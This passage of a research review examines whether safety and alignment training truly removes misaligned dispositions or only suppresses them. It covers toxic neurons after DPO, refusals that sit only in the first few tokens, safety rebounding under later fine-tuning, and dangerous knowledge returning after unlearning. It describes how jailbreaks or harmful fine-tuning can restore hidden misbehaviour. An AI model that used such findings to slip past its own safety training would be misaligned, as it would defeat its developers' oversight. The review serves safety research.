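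The team then repeated the test on language models that write simple children's stories. They pretrained the models on stories with features such as plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and compared them with a control pretrained without any. At the lower learning rate, none of the three fine-tuning methods meaningfully reduced the information about twists that a probe could read. One method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in the control. After 30 updates of training on twists, that share was 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate used in the earlier fine-tuning, compared with 31% for the control. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may be based on only 16 stories.

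### Toxic neurons that fire less

Counting and plot twists are skills, whereas repair concerns dispositions. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied something closer to a disposition, the tendency of GPT-2 medium to produce insults and obscenities. Their analysis concerns the layers of neurons that alternate with attention in a transformer. Each neuron *i* has a key vector **k***ᵢ*, which determines when it fires, and a value vector **v***ᵢ*, which it adds to the network's running state **x**. The layer's total contribution is

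Σ *f*(**k***ᵢ* · **x**) **v***ᵢ*,

where *f* is the activation function.

The team trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments to find the direction in activation space that separates toxic text from the rest, then picked the 128 value vectors closest to that direction. Several of these vectors made swear words or insults more likely. The team then applied DPO with pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

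Training hardly changed the weights. For every set of parameters, the cosine similarity between the values before and after training was above 0.99, where 1 means no change in direction. The toxic value vectors were still there, but their neurons fired less. Small changes to many neurons in earlier layers had together shifted the running state away from the toxic neurons' keys. The team then multiplied seven of those keys by ten, so that the neurons fired more easily. Toxicity returned to 0.458 without further training, and the model was as fluent as before.

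Amplifying such neurons tenfold would probably make most models more toxic, so the last result shows that the neurons still work but not that DPO had only suppressed them. The tiny weight changes are also weak evidence by themselves. They were enough to halve the model's toxicity, so distance between weights is a poor measure of how much the model has changed. The combination of intact value vectors and lower activations is stronger evidence.

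Later work confirmed part of this account and revised the rest. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, a group that includes the lead researcher of the GPT-2 study, examined GPT-2 medium and three newer models with two to eight billion parameters. They took each original model and set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to the values they had after DPO. This produced only a small part of the improvement that DPO had achieved:

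| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the drop due to the toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |

The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half now pushed the running state less towards toxicity, the others pushed it more, and the difference produced the improvement. The value vectors had again barely changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. So the toxic features survive DPO, but a developer can't finish the repair by deleting a short list of neurons.

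*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that the weight change from safety training strongly affected how the network processed unsafe prompts but had almost no effect on safe ones, which is another property one would expect of a switch. Moving the weights further in the same direction made a model with supervised safety training harder to jailbreak without worsening its performance on safe prompts.

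These findings all concern particular models and behaviours. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that such studies are consistent with shallow changes in the cases tested, but don't establish that post-training affects only style or that a model's core reasoning circuits always stay the same.

### Safety in the first few words

Model outputs give some evidence of shallow repair. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared aligned chat models with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers to harmful requests. Their predictions differed mostly in the first few tokens and were much alike after that. An aligned model may therefore continue much as its base model would if anything gets it past the opening refusal.

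Base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, because people in ordinary text rarely refuse something and then do it. Making the opening words of a refusal more likely is therefore enough to make the whole answer safe, and ordinary training puts little pressure on the model to change anything else. Human demonstrators don't write answers that begin by helping with a crime and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful continuation that the reward could penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the same result from the gradients. Once a refusal has begun, the model already predicts the rest well, so the later tokens contribute little to the update.

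Different training can make the change reach further. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, which made it more robust to several common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged version of DPO suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as much as standard DPO overall, and 2.7 times as much between the 20th and 100th tokens. If better examples or a better training order can fix the problem, inadequate repair data is part of the cause.

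A model can still recognise harm after the first few words of a response, even if its safe behaviour is shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of a response and read the activations there. The deeper into a harmful response the tokens were inserted, the more clearly the activations identified it as harmful. The model continued even though it had information it could have used to stop.

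### The elasticity argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a general reason to expect old behaviour to survive. It argues that a language model, like a stretched spring, tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining after later training has changed it. The paper calls this elasticity, meaning both that a pretrained model resists alignment and that an aligned model returns to its earlier behaviour faster the further alignment has moved it.

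The argument treats a model as a program for compressing data. With a suitable code, a token to which the model assigns probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Lowering the training loss is therefore the same as compressing the training data better. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. When it has to handle several datasets *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on at once, Ji and colleagues assume that it learns the average frequency of each continuation, weighted by the size of the datasets:

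*p* = (|*D*₁|*p*₁ + |*D*₂|*p*₂ + …) / (|*D*₁| + |*D*₂| + …).

Let *D*₁ be the pretraining data, *D*₂ the much smaller alignment data and *D*₃ a still smaller set for later fine-tuning. Their theorem states that as *D*₃ grows, the model's compression of the alignment data gets worse about |*D*₁|/|*D*₂| times as fast as its compression of the pretraining data. They write this in the form of Hooke's law for springs in series:

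*F* ∝ |*Dᵢ*| × Δ*ᵢ*,

where Δ*ᵢ* is the change in the mismatch between the model's predictions and dataset *i*, and *F* is the same for every dataset. The size of a dataset corresponds to the stiffness of a spring. For Olmo 3, the training before post-training used about 136 times as many tokens as post-training did. If later fine-tuning increased the mismatch with the earlier data by 0.001, it would increase the mismatch with the post-training data by about 0.14.

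To test resistance, the team fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved three checkpoints during training. They trained earlier checkpoints on text generated by later ones, which they call forward alignment, and later checkpoints on text generated by earlier ones, which they call inverse alignment. The training loss was lower in the inverse direction in all 27 comparisons, although the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096.

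To test rebound, they trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models given more examples in the first stage scored higher at first but dropped faster and ended up lower. The drop slowed once a model was close to its original behaviour. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones fell faster at first and more slowly later. TinyLlama checkpoints pretrained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens showed the same pattern as pretraining increased. If these trends continue, alignment will be easier to undo in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

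### Problems with the spring

The weakest premise is that a model's behavior is a weighted average of its training data. Suppose the AI lies in 40% of the relevant situations in the pretraining text and never in the alignment data, which make up 1% of the total. The average is 39.6%, so alignment would hardly reduce lying. Actual post-training has a much larger effect. The formula describes a model trained on all its data mixed together, but real models are trained on the alignment data last and in a distinctive chat format. Baines and colleagues' charter experiment is a direct counterexample to the idea that dispositions learned from more data are harder to change, since 164 fine-tuning examples outweighed 190 million tokens of midtraining.

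Even if the formula were right, for most cases of damage it should use the amount of text that taught the bad disposition, not the size of the whole corpus. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, that was about 5.5 billion tokens, compared with roughly 3.4 billion tokens of instruction tuning, little of it about safety. The two springs would then be about equally stiff, and the model trained with the misaligned documents ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one.

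The experiments have other possible explanations. A training loss depends on how predictable the text is and how much the model has to change, so the inverse direction could have had a lower loss just because the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text. In the rebound tests, the second round of training directly taught the opposite behaviour, and a larger model may have changed faster because it learns faster from any examples, with no pull from pretraining. The TinyLlama result could also come from the general fragility that Springer and colleagues found in models with long pretraining. Ji and colleagues note that they didn't test elasticity over the whole course of pretraining and alignment.

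Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, accept that models rebound but explain it differently. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound at a given point in an answer is proportional to

−*a* Σ*pᵢ*² + (1 − *a*) Σ*qᵢ*²,

where *a* is the probability that the answer will turn out aligned, and *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the probabilities of each next token in aligned and misaligned answers. A negative value pushes the model towards misalignment. The sums measure how narrow each kind of answer is. Suppose that *a* is 0.9 and that misaligned answers could begin with any of ten equally likely words. If aligned answers always begin with the same word, the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If they too are spread evenly over ten words, it is only −0.08.

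This formula doesn't include the size of the pretraining corpus, so a developer can weaken the rebound by using more varied repair data. Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when they were later trained on ordinary instructions.

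The rebound also worked in both directions. When the team trained base models on misaligned answers and then on benign ones, the misbehaviour disappeared within a few updates. This is reassuring for damage from fine-tuning, where the model was better before, but less so for damage from pretraining, since such a model returns to a damaged state.

One of their results supports the idea that traces of earlier training survive. They fine-tuned models for different lengths of time, then reversed the training until every model behaved about as it had at the start. The models first trained for longer still relearned the behaviour faster. A pull towards pretraining can't explain this by itself, because the trace came from fine-tuning. However, they didn't directly measure the forces in their theory, which covers only supervised fine-tuning with limited data.

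### Pretraining that affects how misalignment spreads

If alignment covers up an old disposition, the disposition might still influence what later training does. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found an effect of this kind in models the size of GPT-2 small. They pretrained the models on artificial sequences for which every task had two valid answers, such as the first or last step of a sequence, and labelled one kind of answer aligned and the other misaligned. They then trained each model to give aligned answers on every task in every domain, fine-tuned it on misaligned answers for one task in one domain, and measured how much misaligned answers increased in the other domains.

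| Share of misaligned answers in pretraining | Spread on the easiest task | Spread on the hardest task |
|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | 15–18% | about 7% |
| 100% | 15–18% | about 15% |

On the hardest task, misalignment outside the fine-tuning domain also rose from 20% to 37% of the rate within it, so better learning of the fine-tuning examples doesn't fully explain the result. Pretraining data still affected the models after alignment training that covered every task, as one would expect if that training had left some of the old representations in place.

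The labels are arbitrary, though, and the "misaligned" answers aren't harmful. At 100%, the model had also never seen an aligned answer before alignment training, which is far more extreme than any realistic corpus. The lack of an effect on the easiest task suggests that alignment training may instead have been incomplete on tasks the model hadn't learned well. If so, more repair data on the hard task might have removed the difference.

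A second experiment by Askin and colleagues is evidence against the idea that the old features are strongly entrenched. They made ordinary chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters misaligned by fine-tuning them on one kind of bad answer, such as bad medical advice. They then fine-tuned the models on one kind of good answer, sometimes on an unrelated topic, such as good summaries of sports texts. In most combinations of bad and good answers, misalignment on a broad set of prompts fell to nearly zero. But the models had been through extensive safety training before they were made misaligned, and the researchers suggest that this may be why they recovered so easily.

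### What would count against this explanation

The simplest evidence against entrenched features would be that they disappear after repair. A researcher can test this by training probes on the damaged model, the repaired model and the matched control. If a probe performs no better on the repaired model than on the control, the repair has removed whatever trace that kind of probe can detect. The story models are the best example of this design because their control was trained without any plot twists.

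The control matters because a surviving feature often isn't the cause of a damaged model's behaviour. The toxic neurons in GPT-2 came from ordinary web text, so a model trained on a somewhat cleaner corpus would probably have similar ones. Both models would then keep these neurons after DPO, so the neurons couldn't explain a difference in behaviour between the models. A clearer feature may even make repair easier, as it seems to have done in Li and colleagues' models trained partly on 4chan posts.

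A probe also can't show that the network uses the feature it detects. To test that, a researcher has to suppress the feature and see whether the remaining misbehaviour stops. Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o model would suit this test because it still misbehaved occasionally when a prompt resembled the insecure code it was trained on. Candidate features include the persona-like directions in activation space that some studies have linked to emergent misalignment. If suppressing a candidate feature made no difference, or reduced misbehaviour equally in the control, that feature wouldn't be the cause of the lasting damage.

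The relearning test would also count against the explanation if the repaired model relearned the old behaviour no faster than the control learned it for the first time. Probes can miss a feature that the network stores in an unfamiliar form, but a feature that could still drive the behaviour should help the repaired model relearn it faster than the control.

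## How quickly removed behaviour comes back

Facts that a language model seems to have forgotten usually return after a little retraining, much faster than a model that never knew them can learn them. There is less evidence about dispositions. One prominent result suggested that they also return quickly, but it disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with more data.

The idea behind the relearning test comes from psychology. *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021) traces it to Hermann Ebbinghaus and describes relearning as the field's first formal measure of forgetting. Someone who can't recall a list of words may still relearn it faster than they would learn a new list. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes that this advantage, called savings, can reveal memories that tests of recall and recognition miss.

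### Measuring savings

For a language model, savings can be defined as

1 − (steps to relearn / steps for a model that never learned it).

Suppose a developer has trained a model to stop lying. To see whether the tendency is gone, the developer trains the repaired model and its matched control on the same examples of lying until each lies in half of the test conversations. If the repaired model needs 60 updates and the control needs 200, savings are 1 − 60/200 = 0.7. A value of 0 means the two models learn to lie at the same speed, and a value near 1 means the lying returns almost at once in the repaired model. Savings are negative if the repaired model learns more slowly than the control.

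Some studies compare a learner with its own earlier progress and others with a model that never saw the material, and this choice heavily affects the result. If the model in the example took 3,000 updates to start lying the first time, its savings against that figure would be 0.98. But much of that advantage could come from related knowledge it has gained since, such as how conversations work and what people lie about. Comparing it with the matched control removes most of this problem, because the control has that knowledge too.

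The repaired model may also just be a faster learner. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), image networks needed less retraining each time they returned to an old task, but after the first two tasks, earlier training also made them faster at learning new ones. A developer can check for this by teaching both models something unrelated:

| | Updates to learn to lie | Updates to learn an unrelated behaviour |
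|---|---|---|
| Repaired model | 60 | 150 |
| Matched control | 200 | 200 |
| Savings | 0.7 | 0.25 |

Here the repaired model learns the unrelated behaviour in three-quarters as many updates as the control. At that speed, it would need about 150 updates to learn to lie from scratch. It actually needs 60, so the savings specific to lying are about 1 − 60/150 = 0.6.

Two models that start at different levels are also hard to compare. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares unlearning methods at checkpoints where the models have almost the same accuracy on the forgotten material before retraining.

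Finally, the form of the retraining data can matter as much as its content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as an overlooked cause of harmless text bringing back unlearned material. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similar problem with dispositions. Models that had become misaligned through narrow fine-tuning at first seemed to recover after a few good examples. When the researchers evened out a superficial property of the data without changing its meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A fast return might therefore show only that the retraining examples look like the original ones.

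### Relearning some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, started from a weakness in earlier relearning tests. If a model regains a fact after 50 updates on that fact, it may have learned the fact again from those updates. Without a reliable baseline, a researcher can't tell whether the model regained the fact quickly enough to suggest that it was never removed.

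The solution was to retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on the others. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing some doesn't help the model guess the rest. For example, knowing when other organisations were founded doesn't help a model work out whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If retraining on some facts brings back the others, those others must still have been in the weights.

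They tested this mainly on Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, using three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, general academic knowledge, and knowledge related to dangerous uses of science. For each set, they made the model forget 785 facts, retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. The unlearning data were plain text, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions.

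Deeb and Roger tested unlearning methods that raised the model's loss on the facts to be removed, disrupted its internal activations, or trained it on wrong answers. They judged each method by its recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method when unlearning did little harm to the model's other knowledge.

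The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because a model that guesses among four options gets 25% right. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, or 83% of the original's margin over guessing. Most of the knowledge had still survived. Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. In one experiment, it reduced accuracy to 25% on the knowledge the model was supposed to keep, yet retraining still brought back many of the forgotten facts.

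To check that the test could find hidden facts, they built a model in which they knew where the facts were. They taught it random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it forget some of them by changing only the second half. Its accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%. In a separate check, a model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31% on the others after the same retraining, so the retraining taught little about them.

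The most relevant result for repair comes from a different experiment with birthdays. Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then made it forget them. Two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%, so the model's accuracy after retraining was also below 35%, not far above guessing. Facts recently learned in fine-tuning were therefore much easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, but *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) also found that pretrained knowledge faded more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge under unlearning, in models that handle images as well as text.

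That work also gives a theoretical reason for the difference. Restoring a model's earlier weights always removes what it learned in fine-tuning without harming its other knowledge. Pretrained knowledge has no such earlier point, and under the proof's assumptions, removing it always harms the model's other knowledge to some degree. If dispositions behave the same way, experiments that damage a model by fine-tuning and then repair it will make repair look easier than it is after pretraining.

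### Models that never learned the material

The natural comparison for an unlearned model is one pretrained without the unwanted material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Deep Ignorance*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. They pretrained one model on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of the midtraining documents. They also applied circuit breaking to the model trained on ordinary data. This post-training method changes a model's activations on harmful material so that they no longer resemble the original ones.

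The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the full set, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model never saw the options together. Before any retraining, filtering and circuit breaking both reduced the models' scores, with little effect on other abilities. Circuit breaking reduced scores slightly more in the first format, and filtering did in the second.

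The difference appeared when the team fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 updates and about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues say this is more than ten times what existing post-training safeguards could withstand, since earlier researchers had generally undone those within several hundred updates. If a filtered model needs ten times as many updates as an unlearned one to reach the same score, savings are 0.9.

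A second test used Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their knowledge of these threats, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. This is strong evidence that circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge, because the Wikipedia text couldn't have taught it.

Filtering has limits too, since the filtered models could still use the missing information if it was in the prompt. 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what these models had already trained on, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to much more training. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data for such training would be harder to obtain than the computing power.

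Developers may not have to filter everything in advance. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine a subject to designated weights during pretraining so that the developer can remove those weights afterwards. Retraining restored the subject less easily in the resulting models than in models put through ordinary unlearning. Like filtering, though, this method has to be in place before pretraining, so it can't help with a model that is already damaged.

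### Copying the outputs into a new network

A filtered model differs from an unlearned one in both its outputs and its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) separated these differences in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages. By the end, the two models' predictions were almost identical.

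But when the team then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. Its outputs had matched those of a model that had never read Korean, so its faster learning must have come from its weights. The team also trained a third network, starting from random weights, to reproduce the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The results were similar when the team tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

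This is a serious problem for any repair that changes only what a model does. In this experiment, the developer had a perfect example for the model to imitate at every token, including tokens of Korean text, and the model imitated it almost perfectly. A real developer has no perfect model to copy and can check only a small part of the behaviour.

The experiment also suggests a remedy. A developer can suppress the unwanted knowledge with ordinary unlearning, then train a fresh network on the suppressed model's outputs. This second step is distillation, which developers already use to make smaller and cheaper models. Lee and colleagues found that the fresh network relearned the knowledge much more slowly than the suppressed model did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation gave less protection when the unlearning had been poor. With one unlearning method,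 the suppressed model still answered 6.8% of multiplication and division problems correctly, but only 62% of addition and subtraction problems. With a better method, the figures were 1.3% and 80%.

Since training a fresh network is expensive, the team also tried starting from a partly scrambled copy of the suppressed model:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβ*N*,

where θ is a weight in the suppressed model, *N* is random noise, β is the size of the noise and α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old weight disappears. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and noise of 0.20 give 0.212. The step resembles the shrink-and-perturb method for warm starts. Here, however, the aim is to damage the network enough that distillation has to rebuild it, ideally without the unwanted knowledge.

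Larger values of α gave more protection but took more training to restore the model's other abilities. For Korean, protection rose roughly in line with compute. For arithmetic, small values did little, and useful gains began at about α = 0.55. At its strongest, the method matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the compute needed for that retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, so it mainly saves a developer the work of finding the bad text.

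The gains were less clear on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, where the team used a milder version of the method (α = 0.25) to remove knowledge related to weapons. Relearning slowed, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge, and other methods had a similar tradeoff. The researchers attribute this to too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on. More text might have improved the result, but the compute required would also have been closer to that of pretraining.

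### The reversal in Tice and colleagues' results

All these experiments try to remove knowledge or skills. Tice and colleagues ran the closest test of dispositions after controlled pretraining. They gave their post-trained models benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data, such as a customer might use to improve a model's coding. If the models drifted back towards their earlier misalignment, post-training had probably left it in place but suppressed it.

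The first version of the work, from December 2025, reported that after about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, the unfiltered model and the one trained on documents about misaligned AI returned to the misalignment rates they had before post-training. It also reported that the filtered model and the one trained on documents about aligned AI stayed aligned or improved. These results looked like the first evidence of elasticity with realistic alignment data.

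In a revision from early 2026, the team reports a different result. They used about 728 million tokens, roughly six times as many as before, with a slightly different mix of questions and code. The models generally kept the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training, regardless of their pretraining, and the team found no evidence of elasticity in this setting. They couldn't explain why the first trend had looked so clear and concluded that they had read too much into it. The version presented at ICML 2026 keeps the paper's headline figures on pretraining and its claim that the effects persist through post-training.

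The models also changed between the versions. In the first, the synthetic documents appeared only in midtraining and totalled 400 or 500 million tokens. In the revised version's main models, they appeared in pretraining too and totalled about 5.5 billion, so we can't tell which change caused the results to differ. But more fine-tuning should give old behaviour more chance to return, so the later result deserves more weight, and the first is no longer good evidence that pretrained misalignment comes back.

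The later result is weaker evidence of lasting repair than it may seem, because post-training had improved most of the main models so little. The unfiltered model would have worsened by only four percentage points if it had returned fully to its old level. The most encouraging part of the result is that the model trained with misaligned documents, the only one with much improvement to lose, generally kept it.

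The fine-tuning data also contained no misaligned behaviour, so the experiment tests whether a repair survives ordinary further training and doesn't measure savings. A disposition could remain in the weights even if training on Python exercises doesn't bring it back. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so another team could take the model pretrained with misaligned documents and the one pretrained on filtered data, train both on the same few examples of misaligned choices, and count the updates each needs to pick up the behaviour. The team would first have to bring the two models to the same level, because they finished post-training at 27% and 31%.

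### Do results about facts carry over to dispositions?

The general lesson from Lee and colleagues probably carries over, because their result doesn't depend on the removed skill being a language. The story models also relearned plot twists faster than their control, and Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect in models whose fine-tuning they had reversed.

Distillation may not remove a disposition as well as it removes a fact. A student can't learn a birthday that its teacher never mentions, but a disposition may slightly affect many of the teacher's answers. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, students trained by misaligned teachers became more misaligned, though less so than the teachers. Misaligned students trained by aligned teachers became as aligned as their teachers. But these students were existing chat models rather than newly initialised networks, so the second result shows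 only that their behaviour changed. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model also matched its teacher, but still relearned Korean quickly.

Deeb and Roger's method doesn't transfer easily either, because it needs facts that are independent of one another. Bad behaviours aren't independent, since emergent misalignment can spread from one to others even in a model that was never damaged. If a repaired model learns to lie about money and then also lies about its work, the lying about work may be new rather than a return of removed behaviour. Only a comparison with an undamaged model given the same training can show whether the earlier damage made it appear faster.

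The largest difference is in how fast the control learns. A model trained without any text about a virus can't work out the facts from a few examples, so filtering gives lasting protection. But lying is described throughout ordinary fiction and news, so a model trained on them has already learned what it is and needs only to start doing it. O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar distinction between precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, and propensities such as toxicity, which don't require such knowledge. They tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text, and found that they didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

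High savings for facts therefore don't imply high savings for dispositions. Suppose an unlearned model regains some dangerous knowledge in 500 updates, while one pretrained on filtered data needs 10,000. Savings are 0.95, and clean pretraining makes a large practical difference. If a repaired model returns to lying after 20 updates and its control learns to lie in 30, savings are only 0.33, but anyone who can change the weights can make either model lie within 30 updates. For a disposition, low savings are good evidence that the repair removed most of the old damage, but they don't show that the model's good behaviour will last.

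## Explanation three: there was too little repair data

When a model still misbehaves after a modest repair, the simplest hypothesis is that the repair used too little data. Researchers should rule this out before concluding that training has changed the network permanently. Academic teams usually attempt repair with far less data than the model's developer used for post-training. A small amount of the right data can also have a large effect, as it did in Baines and colleagues' charter experiment.

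No result can refute this hypothesis as it stands, because someone can always propose a larger dataset. To be testable, it has to predict that the gap between the damaged model and its matched control will keep shrinking as both get more repair data. Even then, if closing the gap took a trillion tokens, the hypothesis would be correct, but the developer might as well repeat pretraining.

### Reading a repair curve

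A repair curve shows the gap between the damaged model and its control at several amounts of repair data. If the curve is still falling at the largest amount, the researcher probably used too little data. If it has flattened above zero, more of the same data won't help, and the remaining gap is more likely due to an entrenched representation, plasticity loss or the wrong kind of data.

It can be hard to tell these shapes apart. Suppose the gap after *n* examples is

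*g* = *an*^(−*b*) + *c*,

where *a* and *b* describe how fast the gap shrinks and *c* is the part that no amount of this data would remove. Each doubling of the data then multiplies *g* − *c* by the same factor. If a researcher measures gaps *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃ at *n*, 2*n* and 4*n* examples, it follows that

*c* = (*g*₁*g*₃ − *g*₂²) / (*g*₁ + *g*₃ − 2*g*₂).

Gaps of 24, 12 and 6 percentage points give *c* = 0, so enough data would close the gap. Gaps of 24, 15 and 10.5 points give *c* = 6, so a gap of 6 points would remain however much data the developer added.

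But if the middle measurement in the second case were 16 instead of 15, the estimate of *c* would drop below zero, and the gap would seem to be closing completely. If it were 14, the estimate would rise to 8.6. An error of one point is common in measurements of misbehaviour, so three amounts of data are rarely enough to tell whether the gap will close. A convincing curve needs a wide range of amounts and several training runs at each.

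### Short, popular posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, report a repair that failed even though there was more repair data than harmful data. They trained four chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on posts from Twitter (now X). The junk set consisted of posts under 30 tokens long with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The control set consisted of posts over 100 tokens long with none of these. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens, and training went through it three times. They then trained every model on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, to restore its ability to follow instructions.

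The four junk-trained models scored 4 to 15 points lower than their controls on science questions that require written reasoning, and 1 to 20 points lower on finding information in long texts. Their risk scores, which measure how far a model follows harmful instructions, were 1 to 21 points higher. Llama 3 8B Instruct was affected most overall. The table shows its scores after training on different kinds of text, followed each time by the same 5,000 examples.

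| Text used for continued pretraining | Science questions, with reasoning | Long texts | Risk score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, unpopular posts (control) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts (junk) | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

The team then tried to repair the junk-trained Llama model in three ways. First, they increased the number of Alpaca instruction examples from 5,000 to the full dataset of about 50,000, which has 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk set. In the other two, they trained the model on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text, or up to 1.2 million tokens of the control posts, and then on the instruction examples. Adding instruction examples helped more than adding either kind of plain text.

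Even the best repaired models were still 17.3 points below the original on the science questions and 9 points below it on long texts, and their risk score was 17.4 points higher. Going by the scores in the table, the extra repair closed about 3 points of the 20-point gap on science questions, 14 of the 23 on long texts and 10 of the 27 on risk. Xing and colleagues conclude that the junk text caused a persistent drift in the model's internal representations.

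They also tried a method without training. The junk-trained model often answered without reasoning first, so they had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, criticise its answers, and then asked the junk-trained model to revise them. After six rounds, it skipped reasoning about as rarely as the original model. When it had to criticise its own answers instead, it made more errors than before. Xing and colleagues take this as a sign that the damage affects more than the format of the answers. But GPT-4o-mini also supplied facts and logic, so the comparison doesn't show what had changed inside the model.

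### Why that repair may have fallen short

The team didn't examine the model's activations, so its conclusion about representations rests on the failure of the repair. That failure has several other, more ordinary explanations.

The web text was poorly suited to repair. As the table shows, training an undamaged model on a similar amount of it lowered the model's score on the science questions from 77.2 to 66.6 and raised its risk score from 61.4 to 75.2. There was therefore little reason to expect it to bring a damaged model back to 77.2.

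Alpaca has a similar problem with safety. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that training on Alpaca raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in a second model. Xing and colleagues chose general-purpose data so that the model wouldn't just learn the tests. That is a reasonable way to look for broad recovery, but it doesn't show what safety data would have done. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that a single safety example restored the safety of models that harmful fine-tuning had made unsafe.

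The repairs also used little data compared with the original fine-tuning. Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 on public instruction datasets and more than 10 million human-annotated examples, about 200 times as many as in the largest repair. The junk text came after this fine-tuning and could undo part of it, and the repair then had to restore what was lost with far fewer examples. Damage from pretraining differs because the developer's full post-training comes after it.

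The reported gaps also overstate the damage, because they measure the repaired model against the original rather than the control. The control scored 5.1 points below the original on the science questions, 4.2 below it on long texts and 6.6 above it on risk. In a second version of the experiment, where GPT-4o-mini sorted the posts by quality, the risk score rose to 84.4 after training on the low-quality posts and to 83.8 after the high-quality ones, so almost none of the rise counts as damage from low-quality posts.

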